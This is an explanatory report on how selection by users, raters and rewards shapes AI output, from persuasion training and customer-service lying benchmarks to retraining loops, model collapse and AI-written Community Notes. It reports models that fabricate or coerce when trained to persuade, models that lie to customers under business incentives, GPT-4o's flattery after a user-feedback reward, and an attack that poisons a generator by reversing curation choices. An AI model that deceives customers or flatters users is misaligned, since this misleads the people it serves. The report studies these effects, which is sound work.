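Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Teaching them to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at detection but hardly changed their behavior. Subtracting points for each bad tactic worked better, cutting their use by more than half, though it reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. With these penalties, the models became only about a quarter more persuasive during training, so a company would have to give up some persuasive power to use them.

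Commercial pressure makes some models lie more, but not all. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) benchmarked 18 models on simulated customer service cases, such as refund requests. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed, so ignorance could not explain a later denial. It then received a business goal that favored the company, with no instruction to lie. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases.

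The researchers also fine-tuned a few open models. Rewarding outcomes that favored the company did not increase lying beyond what chance could explain, and rewarding honesty reduced it. The training was small, so heavier optimization might still increase lying. Rewarding successful deception left the frequency of lies under business pressure about the same but made lies in ordinary conversations succeed more often, which a company would miss if it only counted lies.

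### Training on clicks and conversation length

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on audience clicks to rewrite advertisers' text. Advertisers had long run the same ad with several texts, so Meta had many pairs of ads that differed only in wording. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had drawn more clicks per view, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly.

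For ten weeks in early 2024, researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated well-written ads. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view (about 3.3% versus 3.1%), though the margin of error on that increase is wide, from roughly 1% to 13%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so the text apparently appealed to them as well as to Facebook users.

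Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. Their main outcomes were clicks, views, ads and ad versions, none of which measures accuracy. The experiment gives no reason to think that AdLlama misled anyone, but a rise in misleading text could have gone unnoticed. The researchers did notice that the model tended to write text that was too long, another side effect, so they added a penalty for length. Penalizing inaccuracy would be harder, because checking a claim requires knowledge of the product, not just a word count.

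*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies, typically four, and sent the one with the highest score.

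This made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The chatbot's own model, GPT-J, did not change, so the gains came entirely from choosing among its replies. Each tenfold increase in training examples lengthened conversations by about another 11 percentage points.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer when they enjoy a conversation, which is probably true of many users. But someone may also stay because they are lonely or because the character begs them not to go, and the reward model would learn from those conversations in the same way. Chai also asked users for star ratings on about 5% of replies. Ratings are closer to a stated preference, but they are much scarcer than records of whether users continued the conversation.

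### Creators who copy what performs

Individual creators can do something similar without training a model. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed people who make cheap AI videos for TikTok and other platforms. Some run an "account matrix", a group of several or even dozens of accounts aimed at viewers in different countries. They can see which videos do well on one account and publish versions of them on the others.

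Some creators take videos that are already popular on Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, add AI narration in languages such as Spanish or Indonesian, and post them on TikTok. Many of these videos get hundreds of thousands of views despite clumsy dubbing and subtitles full of errors. Other creators use the same AI template to make hundreds of videos of pets doing a "motorbike dance", and some accounts post dozens a day.

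Successful formulas also spread through paid lessons. Xiaonan, an entrepreneur who runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, charges for access to a group where he shares his most effective prompts, headlines and hashtags. He told an online class that he had earned more than $5,500 from TikTok in one month. People who sell courses have a reason to advertise high earnings, so his students shouldn't expect the same.

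In Chowdhury and Chang's World Cup data, a copied video typically got 29% of the first video's views. That would disappoint someone who had spent a week filming, but 29% of a hit's views may still be worthwhile for someone who can make a copy in minutes. Quick production therefore lets creators keep copying long after audiences have begun to tire of the material.

### What might restrain deception

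Competition can reward quality when audiences recognize it. Logical arguments helped the simulated prosecutors, and some of AdLlama's extra clicks may have come from clearer descriptions. Advertisers who track sales also have a reason to drop text that attracts clicks from people who then don't buy.

But making good items cheaper to produce doesn't necessarily increase their share. In Chujyo and colleagues' example of a market where good and poor items coexist, halving the cost of making good items leaves their share at 93%. The share of consumers who search for good items falls from 3.7% to 1.9%, because fewer are needed to make effort worthwhile for providers. Higher pay per view also can't prevent the collapse that follows when searching isn't worthwhile for consumers.

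Reputation deters a seller from lying only if customers discover the lies and can trace them to the seller. In the customer-service simulations, among the 11 models that lied most, wary customers caught about 72% of lies and trusting customers about 32%. The models lied to both groups at about the same rate, so wariness protected customers without making the models more honest. A company that noticed the damage could retrain or replace its model. The owner of an account matrix has less to fear, because losing one account out of dozens matters little.

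The law can also penalize deception. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, which could include the invented silicone case, but a social media post that exaggerates a death toll usually isn't a commercial practice. AI companies also impose some limits. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI rejected the job as unsafe, but it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

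These restraints fail when lies are hard to detect. If a false claim earns a seller an extra $1 per customer and costs $20 in refunds, fines and lost business each time a customer discovers it, the claim is profitable if fewer than one in 20 customers finds out. If a seller subtracted those losses from the reward when training a model, the training would discourage lies that customers usually catch but still reward the ones they miss.

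## What happens when selected output trains the next model?

A later model trained on the outputs users kept can pick up their traits without anyone deciding that it should, unlike a creator who deliberately copies a hit. This cycle of selection and training is called a *retraining loop*.

Ferbach and colleagues analyze the simplest case. Users keep one of *K* versions according to the choice formula given earlier, where *r(x)* is a version's appeal. The developer trains the next model only on the kept versions, users choose from that model's output, and the cycle repeats.

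### How a preference compounds

Suppose a music generator gives 10% of its songs whispered vocals, and each user compares two versions. When only one of them is whispered, users keep it 75% of the time. If *p* is the share of whispered songs, both versions are whispered with probability $p^2$ and exactly one is with probability $2p(1-p)$. The next model's share is therefore

$$p'=p^2+0.75\cdot 2p(1-p)=1.5p-0.5p^2$$

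The share rises from 10% to 14.5% after one round, then to 20.7%, 28.9%, 39.2% and 51% over the next four. After ten rounds it is 95%, although users' taste hasn't changed.

The share of whispered songs, $p$, grows by $0.5\,p(1-p)$ in each round. This is half the variance, since a trait that songs either have or lack has variance $p(1-p)$. Growth is slow at first, fastest when whispered and other songs are equally common, and slow again once almost every song is whispered.

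Ferbach and colleagues prove that something similar holds for any kind of output. In each round, the average of $e^{r}$ rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance. When users choose among very many versions, their result implies an exact formula:

$$\operatorname{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]=\operatorname{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{t}[e^{r}]}{\operatorname{E}_{t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the Price equation with appeal itself as the trait, so the covariance becomes a variance.

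The link to variance also explains why variety disappears. Appeal can't rise above that of the most appealing outputs the first model could make, so the total gain over all rounds is limited. Each round's gain is at least proportional to the variance, so the variance must shrink to zero. In theory, outputs that tie for the highest appeal survive in their original proportions, and all other outputs are lost.

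With many versions to choose from, each round multiplies the model's distribution by $e^{r(x)}$, so *t* rounds multiply it by $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ideal RLHF multiplies it by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The two are equal when β is 1/*t*, so ten rounds have the same effect as RLHF with a β of 0.1. The odds of a whispered song would triple in every round, and its share would reach 96% after five. A developer who uses RLHF can raise β if the output becomes monotonous, but in a retraining loop the equivalent of β falls with every new model unless somebody intervenes.

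The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures and simulated users kept 2,500. When these users favored airplanes, the output collapsed toward airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, they favored pictures that an image classifier could identify confidently, whatever the class. The classes still became more unequal with each round, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so selecting for confidence also selected for class.

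### How much reference data it takes

Developers can weaken the loop by adding *reference data*, which is data from outside the loop, usually made by people. If half of each round's training songs are reference songs, and 10% of those are whispered, the share of whispered songs settles near 17%. With less reference data, the share can shift much more.

| Reference data in each round | Final share of whispered songs |
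|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% |
| One third | 32% |
| Half | 17% |

The critical share of reference data in this example is one third. While whispered songs are rare, they compete almost entirely against ordinary ones, so picking makes them one and a half times as common. If users' picks make up more than two thirds of the training data, this growth is greater than the dilution from reference data. With 20% reference data, even a style found in one reference song in 1,000 ends up in about half of the output. With 50%, it ends up in about one song in 500.

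Ferbach and colleagues can guarantee that the model stays near the reference data if users' picks make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, where *K* is the number of items shown at a time, because picking makes an item at most *K* times as common. For a service that shows four pictures at a time, the guarantee requires more than three quarters reference data. Less may be enough in practice. In their experiment with two thirds real photographs, the ten classes remained about equally common, while the average reward still rose before leveling off.

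### When selectors disagree

The results so far assume that everyone has the same taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) supposes that some picks follow one taste and the rest follow another, and proves that both tastes' favorites can survive without any reference data. If the tastes are different enough and users choose among many versions, each taste's favorites keep a share of the output close to that taste's share of the picks.

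Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this only when the tastes have similar influence. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the class shares, expressed here as the equivalent number of equally common classes. A single taste left 1.0 class, two equally influential tastes left 3.0, and five left 5.4. But when one of two tastes governed 30% of the picks, the result was again 1.0, so the minority's favorites had almost vanished.

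The number of versions on offer can decide whether a minority taste survives. Suppose 30% of users prefer whispered songs to ordinary ones by three to one, and the other 70% have the opposite preference. If everyone compares two versions, a whispered song wins only 40% of the pairs that contain one of each, and the style dies out. If everyone chooses from a very large number, the minority can usually find a whispered song even when the style is rare. Falahati and colleagues' formula then gives whispered songs a stable share of 10%, a third of the minority's share of users.

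The company that owns the model usually selects outputs too, for instance by removing those it considers unsafe. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models a loop in which the owner and the public choose in turn. Depending on how their preferences differ, the AI model converges on what both like, on a bland compromise, or on the public's favorites within limits set by the owner.

### When selectors cheat

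A competitor could also pay people to pick badly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, show that honest users' average reward keeps rising as long as the attackers tend to favor outputs that honest users also like, but can fall if the attackers tend to favor outputs that honest users dislike.

In a simulation on CIFAR-10, users liked airplanes most, then automobiles, and so on through the ten classes. An attacker reversed 20% of the recorded choices between pairs of pictures. When the attacker chose the pairs at random, the model still made a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles. When the attacker chose the pairs whose reversal would do the most damage, the model learned to produce mostly the least popular classes, such as horses and ships. The pictures didn't look noticeably worse, so a company that checked only image quality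 would have missed the attack.

Adding real photographs brought the class shares closer to those of the real data but did not restore the users' favorites. This is expected, since the photographs contain no information about which pictures users prefer. Wei and Zhang assume that the attacker's own customers have the same tastes as the users, so the attacker can learn the users' preferences from them. They also design the attack so that the reversed choices are hard to tell from honest ones. A company that looked for suspicious accounts might do better, but it could also discard the choices of honest users with unusual tastes.

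### When taste follows the output

What a model shows people can change their tastes. Suppose two song styles are equally good, but people like a style more when it is more familiar, so a style with share *p* wins a fraction $0.25+0.5p$ of pairs with one song of each style. A style that starts at 55% reaches 86% after ten rounds, and one that starts at 45% falls to 14%, so the eventual winner may have had no advantage except its early lead.

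*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that without reference data, any single output can take over if its lead is large enough. When outputs are clearly distinct, the proof requires that output to already make up more than seven eighths of what the model produces, and users' preferences to already be close to it. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about small early leads.

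Their experiment shows lock-in from a more even start. Simulated users who initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats drove the model toward cats. But each run began with a strong preference for one class, and preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round. Fixed preferences would probably have produced a similar result, as they did for Ferbach and colleagues, so the experiment supports the claim that the starting preference matters but doesn't isolate the effect of changing tastes.

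When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten classes remained about equally common whichever class users had preferred at first. With the experiment's settings, however, the mathematical guarantee applies only if synthetic pictures make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data.

A developer can also choose the reference data to protect items that users neglect. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. A mixture designed for this goal achieved it when reference data made up only a third of the total, while equal numbers of all ten classes fell short even when reference data made up half. The method requires the developer to know in advance which items are worth protecting.

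### Models that learn from each other

A developer who collects pictures from the web also collects the output of competitors' models, which reflects the choices of those models' users. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) retrained two image generators side by side. Simulated users of the first preferred warm colors, and those of the second preferred cool ones. Each generator's training data began as half real and half curated pictures.

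The researchers then added enough curated pictures to raise their share of the first generator's training data from 50% to 60%. This made the generator's output better suited to its users when no more than 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the second generator. In a setting where more than 30% did, the same change made the output less suited to them, because the added pictures increasingly reflected the taste of the second generator's users. A company that assumes popular pictures are good training data could easily make its own generator worse in this way.

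Zhang and colleagues also argue that interaction between models can reverse the effect of selection, even when the added picks push a model in the right direction. Their small worked example is not convincing, because its changes grow by 64% each time they pass through both models, so the pair would never converge. Their larger simulations support the related claim that strengthening selection for one model can leave the other model's users worse off.

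*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that a company's private training data can also indirectly improve competitors' models, which learn from its published output. The benefit is presumably greatest when the companies' data cover different subjects.

### Model collapse without selection

A training loop can lose variety even if nobody selects anything. If each model is trained on 1,000 outputs of the previous one, a subject that occurs in one output in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from that sample. If it is absent, the loss is likely to be permanent, because the next model has no examples of it. Errors in fitting each model also accumulate from one model to the next. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*.

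According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the field, Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated training on unselected output causes irreversible defects, including the loss of the rarest kinds of content. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, reports that outputs in those experiments had become noticeably more uniform by the fifth or sixth generation, though the model still worked.

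Model collapse can remove any rare output, including ones people love, whereas selection can remove outputs that lose comparisons, even if they were common at first. The whispered song in the earlier example starts out rare but becomes dominant because users pick it. An accurate but dull explanation could start out common and still disappear. Selection can also worsen random losses by leaving fewer examples to train the next model. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that equally appealing outputs keep their proportions, but they assume that the model perfectly fits unlimited data. In a real loop, some of that variety would probably disappear too.

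Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result in which replacing as little as 0.1% of the training data with synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. It also reports the objection that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups. Several experiments discard the old data in every round, while developers can keep it. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which adding synthetic data to the real data, rather than replacing it, reduced collapse.

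Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a collapsed model could still be useful, and even better than its predecessor. According to *Dream machine*, the evidence for declining variety in recently released models was mixed in mid-2026.

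### Users' choices in real training data

Training models on LAION-Aesthetics or on JourneyDB, the collection of pictures that Midjourney users enlarged, could create a curated loop. The program that selected AI images for LAION-Aesthetics was trained on Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of AI images rated by people. Ferbach and colleagues report that, according to the collection's documentation, the raters were not diverse and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Any model trained on the pictures that the program selected would inherit some of the raters' taste. The researchers suspect a similar bias in JourneyDB.

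To complete a feedback loop, however, a developer has to train a new model on the dataset, and users then have to pick from that model's output. Several rounds might take years, during which developers would also change their methods and add other data.

Companies that train directly on users' feedback can complete the loop much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI wrote in May that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

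Flattery was probably a correlated trait. The signal was useful, since a thumbs-down often identifies a real failure, but people may also give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises a bad idea. OpenAI's usual checks did not prevent the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The users' approval was weak evidence of safety because training had rewarded the model for satisfying the same kind of preference.

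The episode is the clearest practical example of users' choices changing a model for the worse, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much damage the feedback did alone. OpenAI thought that changes that each looked beneficial might have caused the problem together. The flattery became obvious after a single update, without many rounds of compounding.

### Looking for lock-in among ChatGPT users

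In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a slower feedback loop involving people's beliefs. In this loop, a chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users treat the repetition as independent confirmation. They then express the same opinions more confidently, and the next version of the chatbot learns from what they say.

In the researchers' mathematical model, the outcome depends on how much the users and the chatbot trust each other. With 100 users, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if each side gives the other's opinions more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. With less trust, everyone eventually learns the truth. Above this threshold, as with the one for reference data, each trip around the loop returns more error than went in. The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users, which could help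 people correct mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of such a loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They organized the ideas in users' messages into a tree and measured how far apart the ideas were. They were mainly interested in moral, political and religious ideas, where a loss of variety would matter most.

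Among these ideas, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three, though results on other measures were less consistent. When they compared the most active users with themselves over time, the estimated effect of version changes on variety was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

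Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right, because there are only three dates and a new version can attract different people or tasks. The study measured what users wrote, so it can't establish that the new versions had learned from users' earlier choices. Even a real loss of variety would not mean that people had come to believe anything false.

### How closely the web resembles the models

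A model trained on the public web gets much more reference data than the models in most of these experiments. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* says that AI has generated a significant fraction of the data collected from the web, but gives no figure. Graphite's estimate that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles in early 2026 doesn't measure that fraction, because a web dataset also includes decades of older writing, and developers filter what they collect.

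Suppose a fifth of the training data is AI output that users have picked, and the rest is human work. In the song example, the share of whispered songs would then settle at about 11%, barely above the original 10%. Even if users picked only whispered songs, the share could not exceed 28%, because 90% of the human songs would still be ordinary.

Selection on the web is also uneven. Some AI text is there because a person chose it from several drafts, but spammers publish a lot that nobody has read. A dataset that keeps one copy of each page gives popular and unpopular pages equal weight unless its makers filter by popularity, as they sometimes do. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, a score based on users' votes. AI text was not yet common then, but a model trained with the same filter now would learn from AI writing that Reddit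 users liked.

The models may be too optimistic in another respect, because they treat reference data as fixed when AI influences new human writing. Wei and colleagues cite research in which help from language models changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people wrote. If people adopt phrases a model uses often, adding more of their recent writing to the training data would do less to remove those phrases from the next model. Text from before 2022 avoids this problem but contains nothing about later events.

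The mathematics fits the later stages of training better. After a model has learned from the web, developers often refine it on a much smaller set of its own answers, chosen by users, paid raters or other models. Developers build these sets specifically to favor some answers over others, and the sets can consist almost entirely of AI output. A preference too weak to change the web noticeably can therefore change a model's behavior in a single update.

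## Can a selection rule be designed to favor accuracy or broad approval?

In X's Community Notes, users write notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. It uses this agreement, rather than engagement, to select notes. A rule that rewards such agreement is called a *bridging algorithm*. Since September 2025, AI systems have also written notes, but only people rate them.

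### How the bridging algorithm works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which they developed at Twitter. The algorithm predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is how favorable ratings are overall, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint $f_u$ and the note's viewpoint $f_n$ are positions on a line. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive, so the predicted rating is higher. The note's *intercept*, $i_n$, is the approval left over after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoints, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

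The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. People who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint values. The algorithm also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for viewpoints, so if a shared viewpoint can explain a note's success, the algorithm attributes it mostly to the viewpoint. In the original version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

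Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have +1, and μ and generosity add up to 0.4 for everyone.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Share of all ratings | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a partisan favorite | 95 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 96% | 0.20 |
| B, liked by both sides | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.50 |
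| C, rated by one side only | 100 of 100 | No ratings | 100% | 0.10 |

Left-leaning raters rated note A 0.6 above the baseline of 0.4, and right-leaning raters rated it 0.2 below. Its intercept is the midpoint, 0.20, even though 19 times as many raters were on the left. Both sides rated note B 0.5 above the baseline. For note C, the algorithm has to divide a lead of 0.6 between viewpoint and intercept, and because the penalties are unequal, only a sixth of it goes to the intercept. X would show only note B, which has the lowest share of helpful ratings. Twitter's earlier rule accepted any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so it would have accepted all three.

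The original algorithm then ran a second time without raters who had matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts. This rule and a check on raters' own notes removed about half of the raters. The rule is likely to exclude careless and hostile people, but also anyone who is often right when most others are wrong.

In a survey experiment, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than users who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose among algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison tends to overstate the true effect, so the 41% figure may be too high. In a later survey, the reduction for the bridging algorithm was about 26%, though that survey also set a lower bar for including notes.

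### How AI-written notes compare

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Raters could tell from labels which notes were AI-made.

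| Outcome on X | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

AI notes were less likely either to succeed or to fail. Timing may explain much of this. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the penalty on intercepts keeps a note's intercept close to zero when it has few ratings, which makes either verdict less likely.

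For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The average intercept was then 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. Only 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes reached helpful status, because this method discards most of the ratings. The difference between those two shares could easily be chance.

The advantage was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters scored the two equally 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. The paper's abstract reports more positive ratings for AI notes across political viewpoints, but in one of its statistical models the advantage is about 10 percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 1 point among right-leaning ones.

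Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% versus 51%) and called them biased or argumentative less often (15% versus 22%). Critics marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (37% versus 26%), often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI writer also had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which can require special tools to detect.

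### Writers that learn from ratings

The most productive AI writer on X is now the Community Writer, which comes from the Community Notes team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes and evaluates it. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they have also published its code.

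The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025, when X admitted the first AI writer, and September 2026, though other changes on X may have contributed. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings. The team describes AI notes as an addition to human ones, because 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes. But people might have written some of those notes if an AI writer hadn't done so first.

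Even if AI notes replaced some human ones, their speed would be useful. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites research in which notes attached within 12 hours halved further reposts, while those attached after 47 hours had little effect.

Raters' approval influences almost every step of the Community Writer's work:

- One model predicts which posts will get a helpful note. In the largest feed of candidates, it discards 83% of posts.
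- Two versions of Grok, the company's AI model, draft up to three notes each. One of them has had extra training on what raters previously found helpful.
- Another model, trained on earlier ratings and verdicts, picks the best draft from each version, and further models reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't approve.
- A deletion model checks new ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

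In the largest feed, the system drafted notes on 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and got a helpful verdict on 946. If a single normally distributed score had decided which drafts to submit, the selection strength at that step would have been about 1.7.

X adds to the pressure by setting an AI writer's daily quota according to its *hit rate*, the share of its notes that reach helpful status minus the share that reach not-helpful status. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Human notes with enough ratings average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with the same record could submit only about five notes a day.

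The Community Writer therefore learns to please raters, as its designers intended. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that three members of X's team helped write, recommended training AI writers on community ratings. It also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that are wrong, and of the risk that all notes converge on one bland, inoffensive style. Human-written notes could serve as reference data to counter this convergence, but they make up a shrinking share of the notes raters see.

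Miller and colleagues don't report how accurate the Community Writer's notes are, so their results can't rule out helpfulness hacking. They cite a study that found 97% of examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study dates from 2024, before X allowed AI writers. The system has some protection against errors. One of its models compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources, and if a note says a video is old, the source must contain the same footage. Raters can also open the sources, which the simulated audiences that rewarded fabrication in El and Zou's experiment could not do.

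### Broad approval and accuracy

The formula for the intercept doesn't take into account whether a note is true. Note B in the example could be false, and a true note that only one side accepts could get note A's ratings. The rule favors accurate notes only to the extent that people with different viewpoints recognize them as accurate.

False claims that sound plausible are a difficult case. Wack and colleagues collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note between January 2024 and June 2025, before AI writers arrived. They asked 382 people how believable each claim was and how hard it was to check. Publicly visible notes appeared on 10.5% of posts with easily checked claims, but on only 4.6% of posts with plausible, hard-to-check claims.

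People proposed notes on difficult claims as often as on easy ones, but raters were less likely to rate them. For each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale, the best note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings. Negative ratings did not increase, so raters seem to have skipped these notes rather than disagreed with them. The two people who judged each post often disagreed about its difficulty, but random disagreement would normally hide a pattern like this rather than create it.

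Wack and colleagues attribute the gap to reluctance to make an effort, which is plausible, but a rater who can't evaluate a claim about a vaccine trial may be right to skip it. The notes on difficult claims were also slightly worse, with fewer links and more complaints about missing points. Whichever explanation is correct, the system misses more of the false claims that are most likely to convince people.

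AI writers could narrow or widen this gap. They can research a difficult claim in minutes, and Li and Bakker's system had some of its largest advantages on health and conspiracy theories. However, a model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note may learn that posts with plausible claims seldom get one, and skip them, which the quotas would reward. Nobody has tested whether the Community Writer behaves this way.

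People can also manipulate approval. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. Wack and colleagues cite a simulation in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could completely suppress helpful notes on chosen targets.

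### A shortage of ratings

AI has made notes easy to write, but volunteers still have to rate each one. A note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer. Raters may be getting tired of the work, but some of these notes were on posts that few people saw.

Volunteers do more in X's *Collaborative Notes* experiment, which began in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. The suggestions generally improved the notes, and challenges to a draft's main claim helped most. Grok was more likely to adopt factual corrections and added context than opinions about whether a post deserved a note.

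Even so, collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and De and colleagues identify limited participation as a major obstacle. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes. The evidence on improvement is also limited, because ratings were so scarce that the researchers could compare the scores of consecutive versions in only 285 cases where Grok had adopted a suggestion.

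The Community Writer's filters and deletions are partly meant to save raters' time. The team calculates that 29% of ratings on its notes go to notes that reach helpful status, compared with 17% for notes by the most successful human writers. But a correct note may be deleted before anyone else can judge it if its first three raters rate it poorly.

Li, De and colleagues suggest giving raters AI help, such as one model that argues against a note and another that argues for it. This could make difficult claims less tiring to judge. But if the assistants made the same mistakes as the writers, raters might approve errors with more confidence.

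### A feed that limits the loudest users

Designers can also rank feeds by something other than engagement. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a "diversified extremity" algorithm meant to give a fair picture of what people on a network are saying. A small number of very active, extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, and engagement ranking makes them look more typical than they are. The algorithm therefore reduces those users' influence.

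An experiment tested the new feed on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, with 2,000 American users during the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Each participant received the new feed, an engagement-ranked feed or a chronological one. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The new feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-ranked one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

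Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the algorithm only reduced the influence of extreme users and did not moderate content, but according to Northwestern University, it also lowered the probability of toxic posts and raised that of constructive dialogue. If Northwestern's account is right, part of the drop in toxicity was designed into the algorithm, and the experiment doesn't show that limiting extreme users would be enough on its own.

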